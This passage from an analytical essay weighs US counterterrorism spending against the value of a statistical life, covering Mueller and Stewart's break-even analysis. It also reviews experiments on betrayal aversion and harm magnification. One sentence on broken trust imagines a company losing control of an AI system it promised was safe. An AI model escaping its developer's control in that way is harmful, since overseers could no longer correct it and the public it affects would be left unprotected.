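To judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost, a government needs a monetary value for the deaths the measure would prevent. It uses the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount a person will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $70 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $7 million, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. It is not the value of any particular person, whom relatives or rescuers might pay far more to save.

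Most estimates of the value of preventing a death come from ordinary dangers such as work and driving. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a study of whether deaths from terrorism should count for more. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) found that the best available estimates averaged about $6.5 million. They suggested that the figure for terrorism might be double, because people may put a higher value on protection from "more involuntary, uncontrollable, and dread risks" (quoted in Mueller and Stewart). In the risk questionnaires of the 1970s, people attributed these qualities to nuclear power as readily as to anything violent, so the doubling does not depend on anyone having intended the deaths.

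In a 2009 study, Vanderbilt University economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between preventing different kinds of deaths, using traffic deaths as the common comparison. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi Looks at Values Assigned to Fatalities* reports that people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing a natural disaster death, but about the same as preventing a traffic death. The difference between terrorism and natural disasters remained after Viscusi accounted for how likely people thought each risk was.

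The first result, that people valued preventing terrorism deaths more than natural disaster deaths, does not clearly show that they give extra weight to intent, because they valued preventing traffic deaths just as highly and drivers rarely mean to kill. Respondents may have favoured road safety because they expected to benefit from it themselves, which would hide some extra concern about terrorism in the comparison with traffic. It is equally possible that people care less about natural disasters for other reasons, such as a belief that the victims could have moved away. Either way, nobody in these studies came close to valuing the prevention of a terrorism death at ten or a hundred times that of an accidental one.

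### The 4,800 deaths

In the Cato Institute chapter, Mueller used a value of $15 million a life, roughly double the ordinary figure, and concluded that domestic counterterrorism spending would be worthwhile if it prevented about 4,800 deaths a year. The two numbers imply a budget of $72 billion:

$72 billion ÷ $15 million = 4,800

That is more than one and a half times the toll of 2001, every year. At the more usual value of $7 million per life, the spending would have to prevent about 10,300 deaths a year. If it saved 500 lives a year, the most generous guess above, the government would have to value each life at $144 million to justify spending $72 billion, about twenty times the usual figure. So even if the public does want to pay double to prevent deaths from terrorism, that explains very little of the spending.

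The division counts only deaths, although the doubled value makes some allowance for the fear and disruption that follow an attack. It leaves out injuries, wrecked buildings and most of the trade a city loses while police search for a bomber. Mueller and Stewart's other calculation includes these losses.

### How many attacks would justify the cost?

They started from a formula that engineers also use for ordinary hazards:

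benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × share of the risk removed

For a warning sign on a dangerous bend, the three terms would be the yearly chance of a crash, the damage a crash does, and the share of that expected damage the sign would prevent. The sign is worth putting up if their product is greater than its cost.

The difficulty with terrorism is that nobody knows the first term. *Break-even analysis* avoids having to guess it. It sets the benefit equal to the cost and works out how often attacks would have to happen:

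break-even number of attacks = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart used the $75 billion yearly increase as the cost. They assumed that the security that existed before September 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. For the loss they took $100 million, a high estimate for a small attack like the car bombing that failed in Times Square, New York, in 2010. The answer is

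$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. They sometimes describe this as the number of attacks that the new measures would have to prevent, but that overstates it. The 1,667 are the attacks that would succeed if the country had no security at all. The new measures would have to stop 45 per cent of them, which is 750 a year, or about two a day.

The break-even number depends heavily on the size of the attack. If a Times Square bomb would have done $500 million of damage, the number falls to 333 attacks a year, a little under one a day. Mueller and Stewart adopted the $500 million figure after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people but closed businesses for days. In their 2014 article, they also raised the share removed by the new spending to 50 per cent and got 300 attacks a year, of which the new measures would have to stop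 150.

The shares are unmeasured assumptions, but we can check whether they could justify the spending. In the 2014 version, all security together removes 95 per cent of the risk. If that meant stopping 95 of every 100 attacks, 15 of the 300 would still succeed each year, and the United States saw far fewer than 15 attacks like the Boston bombing a year. Anyone who thinks that 300 attacks a year would otherwise have succeeded must therefore believe that security stopped well over 99 per cent of them.

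Some measures do much better on this test than the budget as a whole. Mueller and Stewart calculated that if the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would pay for itself if there would otherwise be six or seven attacks a year the size of the Boston bombing, or one every 60 years on the scale of September 2001. They thought that hardened cockpit doors appeared cost-effective, but that air marshals, who fly armed among the passengers, added very little.

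### Deaths on the road

The reaction to the September 11 attacks also led to deaths. Many people stopped flying for a while, and some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous over the same distance. In 2004 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 extra people had died on the road, more than had died aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the analysis to the full year after the attacks and put the number at about 1,500.

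Later researchers disagree about both the size of the effect and its cause. Mueller and Stewart put the extra deaths at 2,300 by the end of 2003, and attribute them to the inconvenience of airport screening as well as to fear. Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that the increase was mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that stress might have made people drive worse rather than further. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily settle this, because the weather, the economy and petrol prices also affect road deaths.

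Inconvenience at airports continued to push some travelers onto the roads after fear of flying had faded. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) cites an estimate that airport delays and costs led enough people to drive short distances to cause 500 or more extra deaths a year. If that is right, airport screening alone may have caused several times as many deaths a year as terrorism, which killed an average of 104 people a year before the new spending began. The extra road deaths would also cancel out the most generous estimate of the lives saved by all the new federal spending.

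### Attacks that did not happen

A defender of the spending can reply that few people die in terrorist attacks because the security works. Death tolls leave out the deaths it prevented, so cutting the spending because more people drown in bathtubs would be like cancelling a vaccination programme because the disease has become rare.

Break-even analysis allows for this, because it depends on how many attacks would succeed without security. The dispute is over whether that number could plausibly be in the hundreds. Stewart and Mueller estimated how many people would have died in each of nine plots that American authorities claimed to have foiled between 2001 and 2007. They give the total as 1,500, although their figures add up to 1,600. That is around 250 lives a year, worth less than $4 billion at $15 million each. They credited the new spending with foiling all nine plots, even the attempt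 to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001, which passengers and crew stopped.

By 2014, the list had grown to 54 cases in which Islamist terrorists had planned or carried out violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. Some plotters had wanted to destroy airports or bring down the Brooklyn Bridge, but Mueller and Stewart thought this was well beyond their abilities. They also doubted that the government had foiled many more plots in secret. Dana Priest, a Washington Post reporter, often heard officials claim that it had, but when she asked for examples to print, even in general terms, she received none.

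The argument that security discouraged people from ever starting a plot is harder to answer. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone determined to kill could easily have found an unguarded crowd, and that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were working. Neither reply is decisive. The war in Afghanistan was disrupting al-Qaeda in those same months, and a group that could no longer get its people into the United States would have no plots there to count. However, if attackers can adapt by switching targets, much of the money spent guarding particular buildings prevented very little.

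Comparisons with other countries also suggest that less security would not have led to hundreds of attacks. Mueller and Stewart note that Britain spent proportionately much less than half as much as the United States on homeland security, even though it may well have faced a greater threat from terrorists at home.

### One very large attack

Road deaths hardly change from year to year, whereas deaths from terrorism can go from almost none to thousands within a year. Law & Liberty's *Do We Spend Too Much on Preventing Terrorism?* argues that this makes past averages a poor guide to the risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, and otherwise nobody dies. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year, but the actual toll is zero in 99 years out of 100. A 43-year record, such as the one from 1970 to 2012, would have about a 65 per cent chance of including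 no such attack.

According to the blog post *Viscusi Speaks*, Viscusi's median forecast for deaths from domestic terrorism in the coming year was zero, but his mean forecast was 50. The post concludes that the country was spending more than a billion dollars for each life saved. That does not follow, because he expected those 50 deaths with the security in place, and the forecast does not show how many more people would have died without it.

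Smaller attacks can move the average too. The 19 deaths that Mueller and Stewart had counted by 2014 come to fewer than two a year. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (Mueller and Stewart, 2021) gives a figure of about six a year for killings by Islamist extremists. Much of the difference comes from the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, in which one man killed 49 people.

Mueller and Stewart argue that no other terrorist attack, even in a war zone, has done a tenth as much damage as those of September 2001, so anyone who expects worse should explain why terrorists will suddenly become so much more capable. This is reasonable as a forecast, but the record is too short to rule out a once-a-century attack.

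In their second and better reply, they worked out the break-even point for a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York, which might cost $5 trillion. On the 2011 assumptions, the extra spending would pay for itself if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 30 years, a yearly chance of 3.3 per cent. Mueller and Stewart contrast this with Vice-President Dick Cheney's "one-percent doctrine", that the government should treat even a 1 per cent chance that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon as a certainty. At a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the expected loss is $50 billion, so not even a perfect defence would be worth $75 billion a year. If the main worry is a nuclear bomb, the money would be better spent on keeping track of nuclear material, because guards and airport scanners would do little to stop one.

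### Losses beyond the deaths

People fear terrorists more than car crashes and change their behaviour accordingly. After September 2001, Americans travelled much less, which deepened a recession. Law & Liberty argues that a government should count these losses even if the fear behind them is irrational, because the losses are real either way.

Mueller and Stewart included wider economic losses in their break-even analysis. They put the cost of the September 11 attacks at roughly $200 billion, of which $20 billion was for lives lost, $30 billion for physical damage, and most of the rest for lost economic output. They also pointed out that attacks do not always have such wide effects. In 2009 an army psychiatrist shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, and according to their 2014 article, the shooting did not seem to cause widespread fear or much economic damage.

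Mueller and Stewart's basic analysis leaves out the political reaction, which may have cost the most. The September attacks led the United States into two wars. If an attack provokes a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, they put the break-even point at roughly one such attack every 30 years, much the same as for the nuclear bomb. The United States suffered one such attack in the half-century after 1970, so this frequency is not absurd, unlike 300 Boston bombings a year. But they argue that a government that fears overreacting should learn to restrain itself, as Canada did after terrorists bombed an Air India flight from the country in 1985, killing 329 people. They add that extra security did not replace war after 2001, since the United States paid for both.

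### Did intent cause the gap?

The United States spent far more to prevent each death from terrorism than it usually spends to prevent an accidental one. None of the objections removes this gap for the budget as a whole, although a small chance of an enormous loss could justify some of the spending. Other kinds of spending make it doubtful that the gap arose because officials gave extra weight to intent.

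Intent alone does not seem enough to produce very high spending, because murder is also intentional and federal spending on violent crime did not rise in the same way. Murderers killed 14,180 Americans in 2006, more than four times as many as terrorists killed in the 43 years to 2012. Yet by 2008 homeland security cost $15 billion more than all federal work against crime, according to the economist Veronique de Rugy, whose calculation Mueller and Stewart cite. Mueller and Stewart thought that the Los Angeles police, by contrast, were probably good value. The force's $1.3 billion budget would pay for itself if it saved 185 lives a year, in a city that had about 300 homicides and as many road deaths.

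Governments also spend heavily on some hazards that nobody intends. The table that lists seat belts at $140,000 per life saved also lists a 1989 ban on asbestos at $187 million and a limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde at more than $145 billion. The asbestos figure falls within the range that Stewart and Mueller estimated for counterterrorism. Both substances cause cancer, which people dread, so dread might explain high spending on both chemicals and terrorism even if intent plays no role.

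The Department of Homeland Security's method of ranking projects may also have affected spending. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system in which officials gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A stadium that scored 80 and 0 would rank above a railway station that scored 50 and 20, despite the stadium's score of zero for likelihood. Multiplying the scores would have ranked the stadium last. In 2010, a committee of the National Research Council found the department's methods for natural disasters "near state of the art" but could find no adequate ones for terrorism. There are good data on floods but not on terrorist plots, so officials could have overspent on terrorism because they could not estimate its probability, regardless of how they felt about terrorists.

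Elected officials had their own reasons to overspend. As the journalist James Fallows observed, nobody can prove a politician wrong for supporting more security. If no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of them. A politician who cuts the budget will take the blame for the next attack. A politician who cut flood defences might also take the blame for the next flood, but a flood does not usually lead people to expect another one next week, whereas many officials in late 2001 expected dozens more attacks. Some of the early spending therefore reflected a high estimate of the risk, but that does not explain why so much of it continued after the expected attacks did not happen.

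## Betrayal aversion in safety choices and trust games, 2003 to 2022

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing budgets by running experiments in which they state the odds and losses and change only the source of the harm. One line of experiments on trust revealed *betrayal aversion*, a greater unwillingness to risk harm from a trusted person or safeguard than the odds and losses justify.

### The airbag that might kill

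In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact. The second car had a different airbag that reduced this chance to 1 per cent, but there was a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would inflate so violently that it killed a driver who would otherwise have survived. More than two-thirds of the participants chose the first car.

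In 100,000 serious accidents, about 2,000 drivers of the first car would die. In the second car, 1,010 would die, 1,000 from the impact and 10 from the airbag. The participants accepted almost twice the risk of death to avoid the dangerous airbag. People who faced a plain choice between a 2 per cent risk and a 1.01 per cent risk took the smaller one, so the participants had not misread the numbers. Koehler and Gershoff found much the same with vaccines and smoke alarms.

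We can work out how bad a death from the airbag would have to be to justify this choice. Count a death from the impact as a loss of 1 and a death from the airbag as a loss of k. The first car is better only if

0.02 < 0.01 + 0.0001k, which means k > 100

To justify rejecting the second car, a buyer would have to think that dying from the airbag was more than 100 times as bad as dying from the crash. Some participants may have doubted the stated odds, but they would have had to believe that the airbag's chance of killing them was above 1 per cent, more than 100 times the stated figure. It seems more likely that many people ruled out the car once they read that its airbag could kill, without considering how unlikely that was.

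An airbag has no intentions, so intent cannot explain the airbag choice. Koehler and Gershoff reasoned that people trust safety products to protect them, even though a product cannot promise anything. When the betrayer was a person, that person's duty to protect mattered. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) recounts that participants saw more betrayal in treason by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reports that Koehler and Gershoff's participants also felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and chose to punish the intentional betrayals more harshly.

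### Is the choice a mistake?

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2005 that the airbag choice came from a *moral heuristic*, a simple moral rule that usually works well but that people also apply where the reasons for it do not hold. The rule here is to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. It makes sense when a babysitter steals, because the family loses confidence in babysitters as well as money, and punishment may deter the next thief. But punishment cannot deter an airbag, and Sunstein thought a driver should choose whichever car has the lower total risk.

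In *Betrayal Aversion Is Reasonable* (2005), Koehler and Gershoff accepted Sunstein's view that people use moral heuristics but disagreed about when betrayal aversion misfires. They suggested that avoiding a possible betrayal by a safety product may be reasonable. Sunstein still maintained in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005) that moral heuristics produce moral errors, and that we can recognise these errors without first accepting any contentious moral theory.

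It is reasonable to give betrayal some extra weight. A family may find a death harder to bear if it was caused by something they bought for protection, and people may reasonably care about how they die as well as whether they do. Buyers who refuse dangerous airbags may also push manufacturers to design better ones. These reasons might justify counting a death caused by the airbag as two or three times as bad as another death, but the choice makes sense only if it counts as more than 100 times as bad.

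Later work by the same researchers also makes the preference look less considered. Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?* (2011) reported five studies in which betrayal aversion weakened when people saw the risks in visual form, saw positive imagery or chose for somebody else. It also weakened when the possible betrayal was an omission rather than an action. Someone who had concluded that a death from an airbag was 100 times worse should not change their mind because of a diagram. One result fits Sunstein's account less well. He attributed moral errors to fast, intuitive thinking, but people with an intuitive thinking style showed less betrayal aversion.

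A more recent experiment kept the total risk constant, so people could avoid betrayal without accepting more danger. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) describes a survey of 888 US residents in March 2021 about a vaccine for an imaginary, highly infectious disease. More than a third of them were betrayal averse, and this reduced acceptance of the vaccine by 8 to 26 per cent, depending on the kind of betrayal. The preference clearly exists, but the smaller share here suggests that the airbag study's figure of two-thirds may be partly due to how that study posed the choice.

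### Putting a number on trust

Surveys about airbags ask for imaginary choices. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, used real money to find out whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking a risky bet. Each participant could take a safe payment or a gamble, and the result also determined what an anonymous partner earned:

| Result | Participant earns | Partner earns |
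|---|---|---|
| Safe payment | $10 | $10 |
| Gamble turns out well | $15 | $15 |
| Gamble turns out badly | $8 | $22 |

In the *trust game*, the partner decides how the gamble turns out and can earn $7 more by choosing the bad result for the participant. In a second version, the *risky dictator game*, a chance device decides, but the partner still receives the money. Any envy or generosity the participant feels about the partner's earnings should therefore affect both versions equally.

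Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each participant for a *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest chance of the good result at which they would take the gamble. Counting how many people accepted each gamble would not have isolated betrayal aversion, because someone might refuse to trust a partner only because they expect most partners to be selfish. Each partner privately wrote down which result they would choose. If the share of partners who chose the good result was at least as high as the participant's number, the participant took the gamble with their own partner. Otherwise, the participant and partner each received $10. In the chance version, the experimenters put the probability in a sealed envelope beforehand and settled the gamble by drawing a coloured marble.

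Participants do best by answering honestly, since their number does not change the odds. If their number is too high, they may miss a gamble they would have liked, and if it is too low, they may have to take one they dislike.

Someone who cared only about average earnings would accept the gamble whenever the chance of the good result, p, is at least 0.29, because 15p + 8(1 − p) is then at least 10. Most people demand a higher chance because they dislike risk. Suppose Anna needs a chance of at least 0.32 to draw a marble but 0.54 to trust a human partner. These were the American averages, though each real participant played only one version. If the chance is 0.45 in both versions, she will draw a marble but will not trust a partner. Both gambles are worth 0.45 × 15 + 0.55 × 8 = $11.15 on average, so by taking the safe $10 she gives up $1.15 to avoid a possible betrayal.

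The same two numbers also show how much a betrayal bothers her. Give the good result a value of 1 and the bad result a value of 0 if it comes from a marble, or −b if it comes from a partner. The safe payment is then worth 0.32 to her, since that is the chance of the good result at which she finds the marbles just as attractive. With a partner, she reaches the same point at 0.54, so

0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × (−b) = 0.32

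and b is about 0.48. Getting $8 instead of $15 therefore counts about one and a half times as much if a partner chose it. That is a much more moderate reaction than a factor of 100 for the airbag.

### Six countries

Bohnet, Zeckhauser and two colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. With the earlier American participants, the total was 833. The averages were:

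| Country | Demanded from a partner | Demanded from chance | Difference | Partners who chose the good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 35% |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 32% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 29% |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | |

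People in every country demanded better odds from a partner than from chance. The differences in Brazil and China were not statistically significant, and the Swiss one was borderline. Each average came from only 21 to 49 people, so the table does not show that Brazilians mind betrayal less than Americans do. Only Oman differed significantly from the whole sample. Women asked for better odds than men did in both versions, but the difference between the versions was about the same for both sexes.

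Bohnet and colleagues also ran a version with a chance device and no partner. People demanded at least a 0.45 chance of the good outcome on average, which was not significantly different from the 0.40 they demanded when a partner would also be paid. So the partner's earnings seem to explain little of the result.

They ended with the bolder claim that political leaders would rather face a 1 per cent chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8 per cent chance of being killed by a subordinate. This would mean that leaders consider death by betrayal at least a quarter worse than accidental death. Experiments in which students play for a few dollars cannot show whether leaders feel that way.

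### Not wanting to know

One weakness of the method is that loss aversion could also affect participants' answers. People often react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, and what they count as a loss depends on what they expected. A participant who expects 60 per cent of partners to be fair may see any lower figure as a loss and demand more, whereas one who faces a sealed envelope may have no such expectation. Bohnet and colleagues argued that expectations should not affect a rational participant's answer, but loss aversion is a departure from that kind of rationality, so their argument does not rule it out.

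Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, used human partners throughout and changed only what participants would find out. An investor could split $10 evenly with a partner or trust the partner with $30. A trusted partner either split the $30 evenly or kept $28 and left the investor $2. In the ordinary version, 65.4 per cent of investors trusted their partner.

In another version, investors who trusted received a payment based on a decision drawn at random from all the partners' decisions, with the same odds as before. An investor who received $2 would know that some partner had betrayed somebody, but not whether their own partner had. This time, 92 per cent took the risk. When investors could choose between the two arrangements, all of them took the risk, and almost half chose not to learn what their own partner had done. The groups were small, but the results suggest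 that people dislike discovering a personal betrayal as well as losing the money.

That dislike can be useful. In the results above, the investors' partners did not know about the arrangement. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, added a version in which partners knew that investors would never find out what they had done. The share of partners who betrayed rose from 66.3 to 85.3 per cent, which cut the average return on trusting from $6.38 to $3.91, less than the safe $5. Some people evidently behave better when they know that a betrayal would hurt. This supports a limited version of Koehler and Gershoff's reply to Sunstein, because a reputation for minding betrayal can protect people from partners, and perhaps manufacturers, who can respond to it.

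### Does the partner's intention matter?

People might also demand better odds from a partner because they dislike giving anyone else control, whatever that person intends. Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, tried to separate these explanations with 158 undergraduates in Milan. They used the same payments as Bohnet and Zeckhauser but varied how the result came about. In three of the four versions, it depended on which of 17 cells the partner or a random device picked:

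| How the result came about | Average minimum acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| The partner chose it knowingly | 0.54 |
| The partner knew the stakes but picked a cell without seeing its contents | 0.37 |
| The partner picked a cell without knowing there was a game | 0.50 |
| A random device picked a cell, and the partner knew the stakes | 0.47 |

The lowest figure was for partners who wanted a particular result but could not see how to get it. If people simply disliked giving up control to another person, the first three figures should all be well above the fourth. Butler and Miller concluded that intentions are crucial, and that people may even welcome a partner with opposing interests who cannot act on them.

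The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. People demanded almost as much from a partner who did not know there was a game, and so could not intend any result, as from one who chose knowingly. The 4-point difference could easily be chance. The surprisingly low figure of 0.37 also calls for caution, because in follow-up sessions the gap between the two kinds of partner who picked blindly shrank from 13 points to 4.

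Humphrey and Mondorf reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. In their experiment, people disliked depending on a partner who could not intend the result as much as they disliked depending on one who could. Butler and Miller objected that the partners who supposedly had no control had to guess whether the participant's birth year was odd or even. Since students in the same year are often about the same age, a partner might guess better than chance and so have some control. Humphrey and Mondorf had also run the different versions on different days. These criticisms are reasonable but leave the question open. Other researchers have found that people value control for its own sake, so betrayal aversion and a desire for control may both be involved.

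The size of the average effect is uncertain too. The difference between a human partner and chance was 22 points in the original American study but 7 in Milan. In 2016, Quercia repeated the comparison with 136 people and found a difference of 4 points, which was not significant. A modified design with 137 people produced a difference of 7 points, which was marginally significant.

Aimone and colleagues had each of 56 participants play both versions, with the odds in each coming from the same pool of partners. This removed the problem of different expectations and let them measure betrayal aversion in individuals. The average difference was again about 4 points, but people varied widely:

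| Group | Share of participants | Extra probability demanded from a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal averse | 44.6% | 24.0 points |
| Neutral | 23.2% | 0 |
| "Betrayal seeking" | 32.1% | −20.6 points |

The last group demanded better odds when the outcome depended on chance than when it depended on a person. Some of them may prefer to rely on people, but careless answers would also put people into both the averse and seeking groups. Only 25 participants were averse and 18 were seeking, a split that chance alone would often produce. Bohnet and colleagues had given each person only one version of the game because, in pilot studies, people's later answers stayed close to their first. The individual measure lacks that protection but provides information about each person. Betrayal aversion is probably real, since Aimone and Houser found it by a different method, but the average premium may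 be much smaller than the first studies suggested.

### Why an enemy cannot betray anyone

A betrayal requires earlier trust, so betrayal aversion is different from extra weight on intent. The chlorine tank can leak in four ways that separate the two:

| | Someone means to kill | Nobody means any harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Residents relied on the source for protection** | A guard opens the valve | A new safety valve sticks open |
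| **Residents never relied on it** | A declared enemy opens the valve | A landslide breaks the tank |

The dangerous airbag is like the valve that sticks open. The trust game is closer to the guard, although a partner who keeps $22 probably wants the money and doesn't want to hurt anyone. None of these experiments includes a declared enemy, so they cannot explain why an enemy attack might feel worse than an accident. Later experiments on harm magnification come closer to that question.

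If anything, betrayal aversion should make people more concerned about harms from their own side. An ally who abandons a treaty breaks trust, as does a domestic company that promises a safe AI system and then loses control of it, whereas an enemy who attacks does not. Broken trust may partly explain how people react to incidents at AI developers. Betrayal aversion could then partly offset any extra weight people give to enemy intent.

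Betrayal aversion might lead people to overspend on preventing failures by those they trust. Aimone and colleagues describe research in which people acting as managers often paid more for a system that ruled out betrayal by their subordinates than the betrayals could have cost them.

However, trust also makes people think a failure is less likely. Researchers remove this effect in the trust game by asking about stated probabilities, but in ordinary life people estimate the odds themselves. Suppose residents think a trusted operator is half as likely to release the gas as an unknown one, but a release by the trusted operator would feel 1.5 times as bad. Their concern about the trusted operator is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of their concern about the unknown one, so they worry less beforehand even though they would be angrier after a release.

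Betrayal aversion can also lead people to reject their own protective systems. Suppose engineers propose an automatic valve for the first chlorine town, where leaks are accidental. It would reduce the yearly chance of a fatal leak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but add a 1 in 100,000 chance that the valve itself causes one. Expected deaths would fall from 0.05 to 0.0255 a year. If the residents reacted as most people did to the airbag, they would vote to keep the old valve.

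## Experiments in which intent makes the same damage look larger, 2008 to 2020

Moral psychologists have tested intent without involving broken trust, by keeping the damage the same and varying whether someone caused it on purpose. In several experiments, people judged deliberate damage to be larger. This harm magnification differs from anger at the wrongdoer because it changes how much people think the victims lost.

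### Wrongness and punishment

In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared two questions that people often run together: how wrong an act was, and how much punishment it deserves. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, give an example of the kind of story that separates them. Someone puts white powder into another person's coffee, and there are four versions:

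| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| **The person thinks it is sugar** | Nothing happens | Accidental death |
| **The person thinks it is poison** | Failed murder | Murder |

Cushman found that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the person's state of mind, so people judge that the failed murderer did something very wrong, although nobody died. State of mind also affects judgments of punishment, but the outcome influences these much more than it influences judgments of wrongness. Two drunk drivers who fall asleep at the wheel can face very different penalties if one hits a tree and the other a pedestrian. Patil and colleagues, who included Cushman, found the same pattern in two further experiments.

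Intent can still outweigh the outcome when people punish. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants gave deliberate aggression against an object an average punishment rating of 37, compared with 21 for hurting a person by accident. Deliberately hurting a person scored 55.

In all these studies, the researchers set the amount of harm and asked people to judge whoever caused it. Harm magnification concerns how large people think the harm is. If deliberate damage also looks larger, intent affects punishment both directly and by making people overestimate the damage.

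### A chosen electric shock

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, began with the observation that a stepped-on toe seems to hurt more if the other person did it on purpose. They tested this on 43 people. As Bai describes the experiment in *Why a Punch Hurts More If Your Attacker Really Meant It*, a partner in another room, who was really one of the researchers, chose whether to give the participant an electric shock, and a machine either followed or reversed that choice. The participant could see both the choice and what the machine would do with it, so they always knew when a shock was coming.

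Participants gave an average pain rating of 3.62 on a seven-point scale to shocks their partner had chosen, and 3.00 to shocks of the same current that the partner had tried to spare them. If they reported their pain honestly, they were not mistaken, because pain is the harm a shock does and so the chosen shocks did more harm. The ratings might also include some annoyance at the partner, which participants could find hard to separate from the pain.

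The experiment also compared ill will with goodwill, because an unintended shock came from a partner who had chosen *not* to shock the participant. Some of the difference may have arisen because kindness made a shock easier to bear. A later paper on a different kind of harm, *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, included a neutral case. People rated the harm of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 when they were told nothing about intentions and 2.32 when the intentions were good. The gap between the bad and neutral cases was about two-thirds of the whole range. But disrespect is part of what people object to in cultural appropriation, so the harm itself may have varied with the intent.

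Intent can also change how much observers think a victim can suffer. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports a 2013 study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about a patient named Ann, who was in a persistent vegetative state. Participants who read that a nurse had deliberately cut off Ann's food supply credited her with more mental abilities than those who read that the nurse had done it by mistake. In a related comparison, people thought Ann was more able to feel pain if a nurse had starved her for money than if the nurse had looked after her well. Ann's medical condition was the same in every version, so these judgments look more like errors than the shock ratings do.

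### The pay cut and the dry river

Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske coined the term "harm magnification." In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), they reported experiments in which people judged intended harms to be worse than unintended harms of the same size.

In the first experiment, 80 people read about the chief executive of a profit-sharing company who made a bad investment that cost employees part of their pay. In half the stories the investment was a mistake, and in the others the executive lost the money on purpose so that employees would work harder for future profits. The loss was the same, but on a scale from 0 to 100, people who read the deliberate version rated the harm to employees and their families 39 per cent higher.

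Judging a deliberate pay cut more harmful than an accidental one could be reasonable. An employee whose boss has cut everyone's pay on purpose can expect him to do it again, and may also feel betrayed. Kupfer et al. (2026) argue in *Mental states* that people use intentions to judge character because character helps predict what someone will do in other situations. In one study they describe, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they considered neither request wrong. Readers of the pay-cut story may likewise have inferred from the boss's intent that the employees faced a worse future.

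The next experiments left less room for this explanation because they had a correct answer. A town ran short of water, and participants saw a list of the resulting losses flash by, such as $80 to replace medical supplies and $600 of lost crops. They then had to estimate the total. There were 55 participants in the experiment for which Scientific American gives these averages:

| | Total damage |
|---|---|
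| Correct answer | $2,862 |
| Average estimate, nobody meant it | $2,753 |
| Average estimate, a man diverted the river on purpose | $5,120 |

The first group's estimates were about 4 per cent too low and the second group's were 79 per cent too high. The overestimate persisted when Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, it also persisted when participants recorded the total losses separately from punitive damages, the extra money a court can award to punish a wrongdoer. This makes it unlikely that people were simply adding a punishment to their estimate of the losses.

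It is less certain that intent alone caused the difference. Scientific American calls the first case an accidental diversion of the river, but the Association for Psychological Science describes it as a drought, and *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the study, attributes the drought to a lack of rain. If it was a drought, the experiment compared a deliberate human act with a natural event, and people might also have overestimated the damage if the man had diverted the river by accident. The pay-cut experiment compared deliberate and accidental acts by the same person but, unlike the river experiment, had no correct answer to check people's judgments against.

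Averages of money estimates can also depend heavily on a few extreme answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, each had about 27 people. If 26 people in one group had given the correct total, a single answer of about $64,000 would have raised that group's average to $5,120. The effect appeared under several conditions, so one extreme answer is unlikely to explain it, but the true size could be well below 79 per cent. The losses also went by too quickly for people to add them up carefully. With the list and a calculator, they would presumably have reached $2,862 whatever had caused the losses.

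### Does the wish to blame enlarge the damage?

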